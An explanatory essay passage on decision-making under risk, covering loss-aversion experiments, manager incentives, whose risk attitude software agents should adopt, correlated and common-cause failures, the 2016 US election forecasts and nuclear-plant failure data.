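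In this simple version, however, the frame matters only to people who weigh losses between 1.25 and about 1.56 times as heavily as gains. Anyone below that range accepts even a single round, and anyone above it refuses all three. Researchers disagree about where most people fall. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) summarises three meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones). One puts the average weight on losses at 1.96 and another at 1.31. The third reanalysed the first one's data and found a weight of only 1.07 for lotteries with equal-sized gains and losses. Of these averages, only 1.31 falls within the range where the frame matters. But people vary around any average, and more detailed models also allow for people misjudging probabilities, so the effect doesn't depend on everyone being inside the range.

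Other designs gave similar results. Thaler, Tversky, Kahneman and the psychologist Alan Schwartz (1997) had people divide money between a safer and a riskier fund over 200 periods. Some decided every period, and others once every eight periods. Those who decided less often put more into the riskier fund. Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters, in *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment*, let participants trade with one another and found that risky assets sold for significantly higher prices when traders saw results less often and had less freedom to change their holdings.

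The most serious challenge came from the economist John Beshears and colleagues in 2017. They paid participants more than 200,000 dollars in total, and one of their experiments used real investment funds and ran for 52 weekly periods. People who saw results every week took no less risk than people who saw them every six months. A second experiment, which gave the Gneezy and Potters game more realistic returns, also found no effect.

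Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, suspected that many earlier experiments had been too small to detect a modest effect. They ran six versions of the game with 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria. Some versions cut the possible returns to +25 and −10 percent, let gains and losses compound, or lasted 30 rounds. In every version, students who decided for three rounds at a time invested about 6 to 12 percentage points more. One version had the same returns and compounding as the second experiment by Beshears, the editor who accepted the paper for *Management Science*.

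The effect in the game is probably real, but smaller than people first thought. The students typically spent ten minutes on the task and earned about 2.50 euros, so the replication does not show that Beshears was wrong about people who hold real funds for a year. However, Schwaiger and colleagues cite a field experiment in which professional traders showed the same pattern in their daily work.

The format in which people see results also affects their choices. *Effect of uncertainty visualizations on myopic loss aversion and equity premium puzzle* (2021) reports an experiment on retirement saving. With bar charts, people put significantly less into stocks when they saw one-year returns than when they saw 30-year returns. With a curve of the probability of each return, the gap nearly disappeared. Putting more into stocks isn't always better, though, because 30-year returns are a reasonable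 guide for someone who will retire in 30 years but not for someone who needs the money next year.

People may also dislike the arrangement that leads them to take more risk. Charness and Gneezy found that participants would pay to be able to change their investments more often, even though they invested less when they could. A company that commits to a policy should expect its managers to ask for exceptions, particularly after a loss.

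### What executives say they would accept

*A bias against investment?* (Koller, Lovallo and Williams, 2011) reports the best-known figures on firms, from a McKinsey survey of more than 1,500 executives from 90 countries in February 2011. About two-thirds thought their companies spent too little on product development. The executives also considered an imaginary investment that could lose 100 million dollars or gain 400 million. Most would accept only a 1 to 20 percent chance of loss, though Koller and colleagues calculate that the investment is worth making up to a 75 percent chance of loss. (That figure is right if the 400 million includes the original 100 million, so that the profit is 300 million.) The executives were just as cautious about an investment of 10 million with a possible gain of 40 million, which a large company could make many times.

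Koller and colleagues blame loss aversion, but it can't fully explain numbers this extreme. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would accept up to a 60 percent chance of losing 100 million for a profit of 300 million. An executive who refuses anything above 20 percent would have to weigh losses 12 times as heavily, far more than any of the three meta-analyses found. Executives may have been thinking of their careers, or may have learned to distrust the forecasts they are given. If forecasts are usually too hopeful, demanding a stated chance of success of 80 percent or more is more reasonable than it seems.

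Answers about imaginary projects are also weaker evidence than real decisions. The executives had nothing to lose by answering boldly or cautiously, and a survey leaves out the meetings, advisers and rivals that shape an investment. Its other findings depend on memory and opinion. Of executives who had noticed no biases in their company's decisions, 44 percent said it had passed up investments that, in retrospect, would have helped, compared with 58 percent of those who had noticed three or more. People who think poorly of their company's decisions might well report both more biases and more missed investments. Records of the projects that firms accepted and rejected, with the forecasts written down at the time, would be better evidence.

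### Why a manager refuses what the firm wants

The manager who told Thaler that a failure could get him fired may well have judged his own interests correctly. Suppose that a success on one of Thaler's even-odds projects earns a manager a bonus of one month's pay, while a failure brings a 10 percent chance of dismissal, which would cost her a year's pay. A failure then costs her 1.2 months' pay on average. Taking the project is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.1 months' pay to her, so she refuses. She would need a chance of success above 55 percent, whereas the firm gains on average whenever the chance is above 33 percent. Showing her a chart of all 25 projects would not change this, because her pay depends only on her own project.

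Larger bonuses would make the manager bolder, but could easily make her too bold. If failures cost her nothing, she would gain from proposing even a project with a 10 percent chance of success. Rabin and Bazerman see a similar problem in salespeople, who want to book a sale even when the customer might not pay. In Thaler's project, the firm's possible loss is half its possible gain, so the manager would require the same minimum chance of success as the firm if a failure cost her half as much as a success earned her. A small share of the project's profits and losses would achieve this, provided she can afford her share of the losses.

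Another remedy is to judge managers by the quality of their decisions. Rabin and Bazerman describe a 100,000-dollar investment with a 20 percent chance of returning a million. It gains 100,000 dollars on average, but fails four times out of five. They want companies to reward managers for making such bets even when the bets fail. However, it is hard to distinguish a manager who made a good bet and lost from one who made a bad bet and described it well.

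A longer record helps a company distinguish honest managers from those who overstate their chances. Suppose honest managers propose projects with a 50 percent chance of success, while others claim 50 percent for projects that really have 20 percent. A company that dismisses people after one failure loses half of its honest managers. If it waits for ten independent projects and dismisses only those with two successes or fewer, it loses about 5 percent of the honest managers and still dismisses 68 percent of the others. Worthwhile projects with lower odds require a longer record, since ten independent projects with a 20 percent chance of success will all fail about 11 percent of the time.

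Few managers run ten large projects before anyone reviews their work. A company can instead give the decisions to someone responsible for all the projects, as Thaler's chief executive wanted to do. It still has to protect the people who propose projects, or they will stop mentioning the risky ones. It could also pay every manager from the projects' combined results. But if 25 managers share the profits equally, each gets only a twenty-fifth of what her extra effort earns, so she has less reason to make her project succeed.

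### Whose attitude to risk should govern?

A firm's shareholders receive the combined result of its risks, so there is a good case for managers to adopt the shareholders' attitude to risk. The case is weaker when the losses fall on people who don't share in that result. The philosopher Johanna Thoma discusses this for artificial agents, software that makes choices on people's behalf. Each user faces a single choice, while the designer sees thousands of choices whose risks average out. The *moral proxy problem* is the question of whose standpoint the agent should take.

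Suppose software handles compensation claims for 10,000 users. Each user can settle for 1,000 dollars now or go to court, with an even chance of winning 3,000 dollars or nothing. If the cases are independent and everyone goes to court, the designer can be practically certain that the users will win about 15 million dollars in total, give or take 150,000, compared with 10 million if they all settle. But about 5,000 users will get nothing.

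The case for the designer's standpoint is that the designer is choosing a rule for 10,000 cases. Always settling would almost certainly cost the users about 5 million dollars in total. Nobody knows in advance who will lose, and every user has the same expected gain from going to court. Rabin and Bazerman would add that each user will face thousands of other risks, so even from her own standpoint she should usually take a favourable bet she can afford to lose.

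The case for the user's standpoint is that the agent acts for her and she has to live with the result. If she needs the 1,000 dollars for rent, it doesn't help her that a stranger won 3,000. People can also reasonably differ in how much risk they accept, and a human lawyer would normally have to settle if the client wanted to.

When the stakes are small, the user and the designer will mostly agree, because a user who considers many risks together will want what the designer wants. They disagree when a single loss would be large for the user. In that case, it seems right to follow the user's attitude to risk, unless the designer can arrange for each user to actually receive the average. If all 10,000 users agreed to share the winnings, each would get about 1,500 dollars, give or take 15, and hardly anyone would have a reason to settle. Without such an agreement, the software could at least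 ask users whether they want to settle.

The policy-maker's judgement deserves less trust when the policy-maker profits from the total and others bear the individual losses. Suppose the software's developer takes 10 percent of whatever users receive. If users go to court instead of settling, the developer's income rises from 1 million dollars to about 1.5 million, at almost no risk to itself. It would prefer court even if most users, asked separately, would rather settle.

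Rabin and Bazerman describe a similar conflict between insurers. One insurer faces a claim for which a jury would award 6 million dollars on average, but a second insurer has agreed to pay anything above 5 million. The claimant offers to settle for 5 million. Accepting would save the two insurers together a million on average, but the first might refuse, because it would pay at most 5 million in court and might pay less.

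One way to correct this is to make the policy-maker bear the losses its policy causes. The developer could guarantee every user at least 1,000 dollars. Paying the users who lose in court would cost about 5 million dollars, which the developer could recover by taking 1,000 of the 3,000 dollars from each of the 5,000 who win. Winners would still get 2,000 dollars, and losers would be no worse off than if they had settled. A developer that refuses to give this guarantee is asking users to bear a risk that it won't bear itself, though it is much better able to.

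No such guarantee can make up for a death or a serious injury. When a policy risks either, the policy-maker has a stronger duty to ask for each person's consent or to limit each person's risk, however good the total looks.

The guarantee would also give the developer a reason to check whether the cases are independent. If they all depended on the same point of law, a single ruling could defeat every claim, and the developer would owe 10 million dollars with no winnings to pay it from.

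## How does a shared cause change the arithmetic?

In the extreme case, a single ruling defeats every claim. Usually a shared cause links risks only partly, so some losses happen together and others are still offset. The formula for the spread of independent risks then needs one more term.

### Averaging correlated risks

Suppose a company holds n risks, each with standard deviation σ, and every pair of them has correlation ρ. Each risk contributes its own variance, σ², to the variance of the total, which makes nσ². Each risk also moves partly in step with the n − 1 others, and every such link adds ρσ², which makes another n(n − 1)ρσ². The average is the total divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the total divided by n²:

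variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If ρ is 0, the variance of the average is σ²/n, the same as for independent risks. If ρ is positive, adding risks shrinks (1 − ρ)/n towards zero, but ρσ² remains however many the company adds.

The *effective number* is the number of independent risks whose average would have the same spread. It equals n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which follows from setting σ² divided by the effective number equal to the variance above. For positive ρ, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1, a million risks average out no better than ten independent ones.

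Thaler's 25 projects have an expected gain of 12.5 million dollars at any correlation, but the chance of an overall loss varies a lot with the correlation. The chances below come from a bell-curve approximation of the total, which gives 4.8 percent for independent projects, compared with the exact figure of 5.4 percent.

| Correlation | Effective number of projects | Standard deviation of the total (millions) | Chance of an overall loss | Same chance with unlimited projects |
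|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 7.5 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 13.8 | 18% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 21.5 | 28% | 27% |

At a correlation of 0.3, adding projects would give the chief executive almost no further protection. By the earlier rule of thumb, a company needs 36 independent projects to reduce the chance of a loss to about 2 percent. It needs 56 at a correlation of 0.01 and 126 at 0.02. Above 1/36, or about 0.028, no number of projects is enough. Few companies could tell a correlation of 0.02 from one of 0.03, so a claim that a portfolio is safe because it is large deserves suspicion unless there is a reason to expect the projects to be almost unrelated.

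Negative correlation would help, because one project's failure would make another's success more likely. But the projects in a large group can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. If A tends to move against B, and B against C, then A and C tend to move together. With 25 equally correlated projects, the correlation between any two can't be below −1/24.

The same arithmetic applies to evidence. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of sources with related errors is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent sources. If a company asks ten consultants about a project and all ten have read the same market report, it learns much less than it would from ten independent opinions.

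### A hundred systems and one shock

Variance is a poor measure of risk when failures are rare and one cause can produce all of them at once. If 100 systems each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The chance that all of them fail is 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

Suppose half of each system's risk comes from a single source, such as a faulty update sent to all of them. In a *common-shock model* of this case, one rare event makes every system fail, and otherwise the systems fail independently. The shock has a 0.5 percent chance of happening in a year. In a year without it, each system has a 0.5025 percent chance of failing, so its overall risk is still 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005025 = 1 percent.

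The chance that no system fails in a given year is now 0.995 × 0.994975¹⁰⁰, or about 60 percent, so at least one fails in only 40 percent of years, but all 100 fail together once in 200 years on average.

The expected number of failures is 1 in both cases, because expected values add up whether or not the risks are independent. If each failure costs 1 million dollars, the expected loss is 1 million a year in both cases too, and a company that compares only expected losses can't tell the two fleets apart. Yet if the company has 20 million dollars in reserve, the independent fleet has less than one chance in a billion billion of using it up in a year, and the other fleet has one chance in 200. (Expected loss does reveal the difference if the hundredth failure costs more than the first, for example because the repair crews are already busy. The company then has to estimate that extra cost, not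 just count failures.)

Past results can also mislead. Over ten years, there is a 95 percent chance the shock never happens. In that case, the fleet with the shared flaw has about 5 failures, while an independent fleet has about 10. Someone choosing between them by their records would probably pick the fleet with the shared flaw.

A shared cause helps when a single failure would end the whole programme, because the chance of at least one failure is 40 percent in the correlated fleet and 63 percent in the independent one. It hurts when systems serve as backups. If a hospital can run on either of two systems, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000 when they are independent and about 1 in 200 with the shared shock, so the second system only halves the risk of relying on one.

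### A limit that needs no independence

The chance that at least one of several failures happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the *union bound*. It holds however the failures depend on one another, because the sum counts every outcome with a failure at least once, and counts an outcome with three failures three times.

The bound is useless for the 100 systems because their chances of failure add up to 100 percent, but it works well when the sum is small. An organisation that wants at most a 1 percent chance of any failure among 20 products can allow each product a 0.05 percent chance, without knowing how the failures are related. If the products turn out to be independent, the chance of any failure is 0.995 percent, only slightly below the bound.

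A similar argument limits the probability of many failures at once. If k or more systems fail with probability q, those cases contribute at least k × q to the expected number of failures. One failure is expected among the 100 systems, so the chance that ten or more fail is at most 10 percent, and the chance that all fail is at most 1 percent. If the company doesn't know how the systems are related, it can't rule out a 1 percent chance of losing all of them, though it practically could if it knew they were independent.

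All these limits depend on accurate estimates of the individual risks. If a product's real risk is ten times its stated risk, the sum will be too low.

### Why one correlation is not enough

Even a small correlation can greatly raise the chance that rare failures happen together. If two systems each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed is p + (1 − p)ρ. With p at 1 percent and ρ at 0.1, one failure raises the other system's chance of failing from 1 percent to 10.9 percent.

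The correlation between pairs of loans doesn't determine how the risk changes after a second default. *Moody's Correlated Binomial Default Distributions for Inhomogeneous Portfolios* takes a model in which the correlation between the remaining loans stays the same after each default, and modifies it so that the correlation decays as defaults accumulate. In the original model, at the values above, the chance of the next default rises from 1 percent to 10.9 percent after one default, 19.8 percent after two and 27.8 percent after three. If the correlation instead falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each default, those chances are 10.9, 14.2 and 15.3 percent. Any two loans have the same correlation in both versions, so data on pairs can't distinguish them.

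The difference can be far larger. Suppose each year has about a 2 percent chance of extreme heat, which gives each of the 100 systems about a 50 percent chance of failing, and no system fails in other years. Each system's risk is again 1 percent, and the correlation is about 0.5, as in the common-shock model.

| | Independent | Common shock | Extreme heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two systems | 0 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
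| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 63% | 40% | 2% |
| Chance that 40 or more fail | practically 0 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically 0 | 0.5% | practically 0 |

A company that could survive 60 failures but not 100 has more to fear from the shock, while one that could survive only 30 has more to fear from the heat. Neither company can work out which danger it faces from the single chance and the correlation alone.

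Both cases belong to a family that *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) describes for loans. A failure rate Q, the same for every unit, is drawn at random, and then the units fail independently at that rate. In the shock model, Q is 100 percent once in 200 years and about 0.5 percent otherwise. The correlation depends only on the average of Q and the average of Q². The chance that three given units all fail is the average of Q³, the chance that four all fail is the average of Q⁴, and so on, and the correlation does not determine any of these. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) works out every possible joint distribution of defaults for interchangeable loans with a given default rate and correlation. A bank can then look at the worst of these distributions instead of relying on one model.

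Thaler's projects show how much this can matter even when failures are common. With a correlation of ⅓, the bell curve gives a 29 percent chance of an overall loss. If the correlation arises because the projects' common success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the correct figure is 35 percent, and all 25 projects fail 4 percent of the time. If it arises because a single coin toss decides all the projects one time in three, and they are otherwise independent, the chance of a loss is only 20 percent, but all 25 fail 17 percent of the time. The 18 and 28 percent in the first table are therefore only approximate.

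### Where dependence comes from

Since the numbers leave so much open, it helps to ask what the shared cause would be.

The common-shock model is the best fit when systems share a part, such as a component, a supplier or a piece of software, because a fault in that part can make every system fail even if everything else works. If half the systems used a different part, no single part's fault could stop all of them, but the company would have two parts to maintain and two ways to have a partial failure.

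Other risks share only an environment. A recession makes each borrower more likely to default, though not all of them will. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) assumes that each borrower's chance of default rises with a common risk factor, which may be observable, such as a market index, or hidden. Banks' capital rules use a formula of this type. A lender can't prevent a recession, but it can lend less to people who would all be hurt by the same one.

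Failures can also spread from unit to unit, as when one bank's collapse bankrupts another that had lent to it. Suppose two systems each have a 1 percent chance of failing on their own, and if either fails, it has a 50 percent chance of bringing down the other. The chance that both fail rises from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. Each system's own risk also rises, from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, whereas the shared shock in the earlier example left each unit's risk unchanged. In a large group, if each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures, one initial failure leads to an average of two in total. If each causes 0.9, the total is ten. Cutting connections between units can therefore prevent many more failures than slightly improving each unit.

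Real groups often combine these causes. *Modeling portfolio loss distribution under infectious defaults and immunization* (2025) models defaults that spread between companies whose risk also depends on a shared factor. The covariance between two defaults (their correlation times their standard deviations) then has two parts: the average covariance once the state of the shared factor is known, and the variance of the default rate across states. The company should separate the units if spreading causes most of the covariance, but separation will achieve little if the shared factor does.

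### When the forecast is the shared cause

Systems that share no parts and never affect one another can still be dependent if one person or method estimated the risk of all of them. Suppose a developer plans 20 releases and thinks each has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure. If that estimate is right and the releases are independent, the chance of three or more failures is 0.1 percent.

But the 1 percent may be an average over two possibilities. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the developer's tests work well and the true rate is 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that the tests miss something important and the true rate is 9.1 percent. The average is still 1 percent (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 9.1). The chance that three or more of the 20 releases fail is 27 percent if the true rate is 9.1 percent, and practically zero if it is 0.1 percent. The overall chance of three or more failures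 is therefore 2.7 percent (0.1 × 27), which is 27 times what the developer would calculate from a fixed rate of 1 percent, even though the correlation between two releases is only 0.07.

Making many releases doesn't bring the number of failures close to its average. With 2,000 releases the average is 20 failures, but the developer will probably see either about 2 or about 180.

The releases are physically independent, since none of them affects the others and the true failure rate is fixed, but the developer can't treat them as independent because a failure in one is strong evidence about the others. If the first release fails, the chance that the tests are bad rises from 10 percent to 91 percent, and the estimated risk of the next release rises from 1 percent to 8.3 percent. If the first 20 all succeed, the estimate falls to about 0.25 percent.

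This makes uncertainty about the rate easier to handle than a shared part, if the developer can learn in time. If she makes one release at a time, waits long enough for a failure to show and stops when she sees one, she will never reach three failures. If she makes all 20 releases on the same day, or the failures take years to appear, she gets no warning in time. A standing policy of releasing everything that passes the tests is therefore much riskier without a rule for when to suspend it.

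### The 2016 election forecasts

Forecasters of the 2016 US presidential election had much the same data but made different assumptions about shared error. Each state has a number of electoral votes, nearly all states give all of theirs to the candidate who wins the state, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to become president. Donald Trump lost the national popular vote to Hillary Clinton by 2.1 percentage points but won 306 electoral votes to her 232.

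*An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) reports that forecasts put the probability of a Clinton victory at 71 to over 99 percent. *Lost in a Gallup* (UC Press) lists 71.4 percent for Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight, about 85 for the *New York Times*, 98.2 for the *Huffington Post* and 99 for the Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang. Wang's site had shown 98 to 99 percent for some time, but his final figure, given on election day in *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016), was 93 percent, based on a revised assumption about polling error.

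Trump won by narrowly taking Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where the polls had shown Clinton ahead. Chance's *Epic Fail?* reports that on the morning of the election, FiveThirtyEight gave him a 21.1 percent chance of winning Michigan, 23.0 percent for Pennsylvania and 16.5 percent for Wisconsin. If the three results had been independent, his chance of winning all three would have been 0.8 percent. If they had been as closely linked as those figures allow, it would have been 16.5 percent, because winning all three cannot be more likely than winning Wisconsin.

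Combining polls smooths out their errors only if the errors have different causes, and in 2016 almost all the swing-state polls overstated Clinton's position by two to six percent (Quanta Magazine, 2016). If, for example, each poll has a typical error of 3 points of its own and another 2 points that it shares with all other polls, the correlation between two polls is 2²/(2² + 3²) = 0.31. By the formula, any number of such polls is then worth at most 3.25 independent ones. The political scientist Drew Linzer had 1,371 state polls for his Daily Kos forecast, and gave Clinton an 88 percent chance of winning.

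Wang's method makes the effect easy to check, since it turns on a single number. He worked out how far all the polls would have to move in the same direction to produce a tie, which on election day was 2.2 points. He then compared this with the likely size of a shared error. Two days before the election, in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (2016), Wang called choosing that size "an exercise in judgment, to put it mildly". He used a curve with more room for extreme errors than the usual bell curve (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom). With that curve and his final lead of 2.2 points, the results are as follows:

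| Typical shared error | Clinton's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% |
| 1.1 points | 93% |
| 2 points | 82% |
| 4 points | 69% |

Changing this one assumption can produce almost the whole range of published forecasts. In a post on the Princeton Election Consortium site that December, Wang wrote that he had assumed a shared error of less than 1 point, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about 4. With a shared error of 4 points, Wang's own method gives a result close to FiveThirtyEight's 71 percent.

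Wang accepted the blame and wrote that the number had seemed like a minor parameter when he set it. Before the 2020 election he added, again on the Princeton Election Consortium site, that an error of 2 points would have put Clinton's chance at 68 percent. That figure seems to be a slip, because he used a lead of 1.1 points, whereas his final post had 2.2, which gives the 82 percent in the table. His main point stands, but using a 2-point error would have brought his estimate only about halfway to FiveThirtyEight's.

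Other forecasters gave similar accounts. The statistician Andrew Gelman and a colleague, Kremp, had built a forecast that allowed for correlated errors between the states' polls. But when they updated it with early vote tallies, they treated the errors in those tallies as independent. Gelman (2016) admitted in *Election forecasting updating error* that this wrongly pushed the forecast close to 100 percent. Natalie Jackson, who made the HuffPost forecast, wrote that she had trusted the polls too much because they so consistently showed Clinton leading in the states she needed, and that Silver had been right about errors in the same direction. Jackson still blamed the data rather than the structure of her model, which is hard to accept because a forecast made from polls has to include the chance that the polls are wrong together.

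Linzer's case is the most instructive because he had considered the question beforehand. Just before the 2016 election, he argued that polling errors are less correlated across states than people might expect. In 2012 the polls had underestimated Barack Obama slightly on average but had overestimated him in 22 states. After the 2016 election, he reported in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016) that almost all the errors were in the same direction, underestimating Trump by 5 points on average. He could learn little about how errors would behave in a bad year from 2012, when they happened to be small and mixed.

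Linzer and Silver still disagreed about what had gone wrong. Linzer wrote that the state polls had been off by amounts not seen in decades, and that no reasonable poll-based forecast could have predicted a Trump victory. FiveThirtyEight called the error modest and in line with past ones. Kennedy and colleagues support parts of both accounts, finding that the national polls were among the most accurate since 1936 but that polls in the Upper Midwest clearly underestimated Trump. FiveThirtyEight also found that Clinton had beaten her polling average in 11 states, including California and New York, so the polls did not simply share one error across all states. FiveThirtyEight's simulations included errors that affected a region or a demographic group as well as the whole country, and a regional error decided the election.

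Kennedy and colleagues found good evidence for two causes of error that many polls shared. About 13 percent of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania chose a candidate in the final week, and in Wisconsin these voters favoured Trump by nearly 30 points. If earlier polls had in effect split them evenly, their late decisions alone would have moved the margin there by about 4 points. College graduates were also more likely both to answer polls and to support Clinton, and many state polls did not correct for this. Averaging in more polls with the same flaw would have reduced random error but not the error the polls shared.

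FiveThirtyEight says accounting for shared error was the single most important reason it gave Trump a higher chance than other forecasts did, but it also allowed for more uncertainty because about 12 percent of voters were undecided or backed other candidates, compared with 3 percent in 2012. One election can't prove that 71 percent was the right estimate of Clinton's chances. Trump's victory counts heavily against a forecast of 99 percent, but an uninformed guess of 50 percent would have looked better than FiveThirtyEight's forecast.

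A forecaster can also make results too independent while trying to be cautious. In 2020, Gelman noticed in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* that in FiveThirtyEight's simulations where Trump won California, a safe Democratic state, he won the election only 60 percent of the time. Anything that won him California should have won him nearly everywhere else. Gelman guessed that FiveThirtyEight had added a separate large error to each state, which made strange results in single states more likely without making them occur together.

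The forecasters had little evidence for estimating the size of the error that polls share, because each election provides only one observation of it, however many polls there are. Wang looked at the previous six presidential elections and found an average error of 0.6 points. FiveThirtyEight looked at eleven, going back to 1972.

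## How is correlation measured when failures are rare?

Engineers and lenders face the same shortage of evidence as the election forecasters. If two independent systems each fail once in 100 uses, both fail in the same use once in 10,000. If each fails once in 1,000 uses, both fail once in a million. More reliable systems therefore produce far less data on joint failures, the failures that matter most to anyone who relies on a backup.

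The right method depends on how many failures there are to study. An analyst can count how often systems fail together when there have been many failures, but when there have been none, she can only ask experts or list what the systems have in common.

### Counting joint failures

The most direct method is to run two systems on the same trials and count how often both fail, as researchers have done with separately written versions of a program. Suppose each system fails on 100 of the same 10,000 tasks, and both fail on 10. If their failures were independent, we would expect both to fail on about 1. The joint failure rate is 0.1 percent, so the correlation is (0.001 − 0.01²)/(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.09.

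Ten joint failures are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The long-run average could reasonably be anywhere from 5 to 18 joint failures per 10,000 tasks, which means a correlation between 0.04 and 0.17. If the correlation stayed the same but each system failed only once in 1,000 tasks, the analyst would need about 110,000 tasks to see ten joint failures.

The trials also have to resemble real use. If both systems crash when the power flickers, 10,000 tasks on a steady supply will not reveal it.

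### Comparing batches

Sometimes nobody knows which units failed together, but there are failure counts for each batch, factory or site. If units fail independently with probability p, the number of failures in a batch of m units has variance mp(1 − p). A cause that affects some batches more than others makes the variance larger than this.

The *beta-binomial model* describes this by giving each batch its own random failure rate, as in the loan models above, and drawing that rate from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The variance of the count becomes mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between two units in the same batch.

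Suppose a factory has 20 batches of 50 units, and 5 percent of units fail. If units fail independently, the variance of failures per batch is 50 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.375. If the actual variance is twice that, 4.75, then 1 + 49ρ = 2 and the correlation ρ is about 0.02. To check whether this could be luck, the analyst multiplies the variance ratio by the number of batches minus one, which gives 2 × 19 = 38. If the units were independent, a figure that high would occur less than 1 percent of the time. So 50 failures among 1,000 units are enough to detect a small correlation.

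The test needs batches with several failures. If only 1 unit in 1,000 failed, the 20 batches would have about one failure between them, and the analyst would learn nothing about correlation. The test also can't identify why counts are uneven, since some batches may be older. Most importantly, it can't detect a flaw equally present in every batch. A design error in all 1,000 units would raise the average failure rate but could leave the counts as even as before.

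### Yearly default rates

Lenders can treat each year as a batch. Suppose a bank has 100,000 similar loans, and its yearly default rates over ten years are 0.5, 0.8, 0.6, 1.0, 3.0, 2.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 percent. The average is 1 percent and the standard deviation is 0.84 percentage points. If the loans were independent and the risk constant, the standard deviation would be only 0.03 points, so nearly all the variation comes from something the borrowers share. With this many loans, the correlation between two defaults is approximately the variance of the yearly rate divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average default rate, or 0.0084²/0.0099 = 0.007.

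Even a correlation this small means, by the formula for the effective number, that the 100,000 loans average out no better than about 140 independent ones.

The estimate is also fragile, falling from 0.007 to 0.003 without the worst year. The bank has ten observations for measuring correlation, not 100,000, and probably fewer, because a recession can last more than one year. If the bank started lending to riskier customers halfway through, some of the variation would reflect its own decisions instead of a shared cause.

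Credit models often use a different, larger number, the *asset correlation*. In these models, each borrower has a hidden level of financial strength and defaults when it falls below a threshold. If strength follows a bell curve, an asset correlation of 0.08 produces the default correlation of 0.007 in this example, so confusing the two would cause an error of more than a factor of ten.

### Common-cause failures in nuclear plants

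The nuclear industry has probably done the most to measure joint failures directly. Reactors have duplicate pumps, valves and generators, so a serious accident usually requires several of them to fail together. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of two or more components within a short time from a single shared cause. The database that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has four criteria, which Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) list in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*:

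- Two or more components in the same system of the same plant fail or deteriorate.
- They do so close enough in time to put the system's safety function in doubt.
- The failures have a single cause, and something the components share, such as their design or maintenance, exposes the rest of the group to it.
- The cause is not a failure of equipment outside the components themselves.

Common-cause failures are so rare that countries pool their records. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, report 2,197 events from a project whose nine member countries operate about 48 percent of the world's reactors. The records cover 209,430 group-years, where a group is a set of similar components that do the same job in one system. Each group therefore averaged about one event per century. Every component in the group failed completely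 in only 173 events, or about once in 1,200 group-years, so a single plant's own records would almost never include such a failure.

The simplest way to use such data is the *beta factor model*, a common-shock model in which β is the share of each component's failure probability that comes from causes that disable the whole group. If each component fails 1 percent of the time and β is 0.05, the whole group fails at least 0.05 percent of the time, however many components it has. The model leaves out causes that disable only some of the group, such as two components out of three.

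In the *alpha factor model*, the alpha factor αₖ is the share of failure events in a group in which exactly k components fail from the same cause. If pairs of pumps have 100 failure events, and both pumps fail from the same cause in 2 of them, α₂ is 0.02. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the commission's analysts, uses this model because analysts can calculate the factors directly from records of events.

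### Two pumps

To get from α₂ to a probability, an analyst needs to know how the plant tests its pumps. Under *staggered testing*, the plant tests one pump at a time and checks the other only if the first fails. Each test can reveal either a failure confined to that pump or a shared one, so α₂ is the shared part of a single pump's failure probability. Suppose each pump fails 1 percent of the time and α₂ is 0.0205, Idaho National Laboratory's general estimate for pairs of components. There are two ways to lose both pumps:

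- A shared cause disables them, with probability 0.0205 × 0.01 = 0.0002.
- They fail separately at the same time, with probability (0.9795 × 0.01)² = 0.0001.

The total probability that both pumps fail is 0.0003, three times what it would be if their failures were independent. About 2 percent of failures have a shared cause, but these account for two-thirds of the cases in which both pumps fail. The correlation between the two pumps' failures is about 0.02.

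If the plant instead tests both pumps together, each round gives two chances to find a failure confined to one pump and one chance to find a shared failure. The same α₂ then implies a shared probability of 0.0004, twice as high. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, notes that event records don't normally state which kind of testing the plant used, so analysts have to assume one.

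Adding pumps to a group improves reliability much less than it would if the pumps failed independently. The table uses the laboratory's general estimates for groups of two, three and four pumps, again assuming staggered testing and a 1 percent failure probability for each pump.

| Pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 in a million | 300 in a million |
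| 3 | 1 in a million | 50 in a million |
| 4 | 0.01 in a million | 26 in a million |

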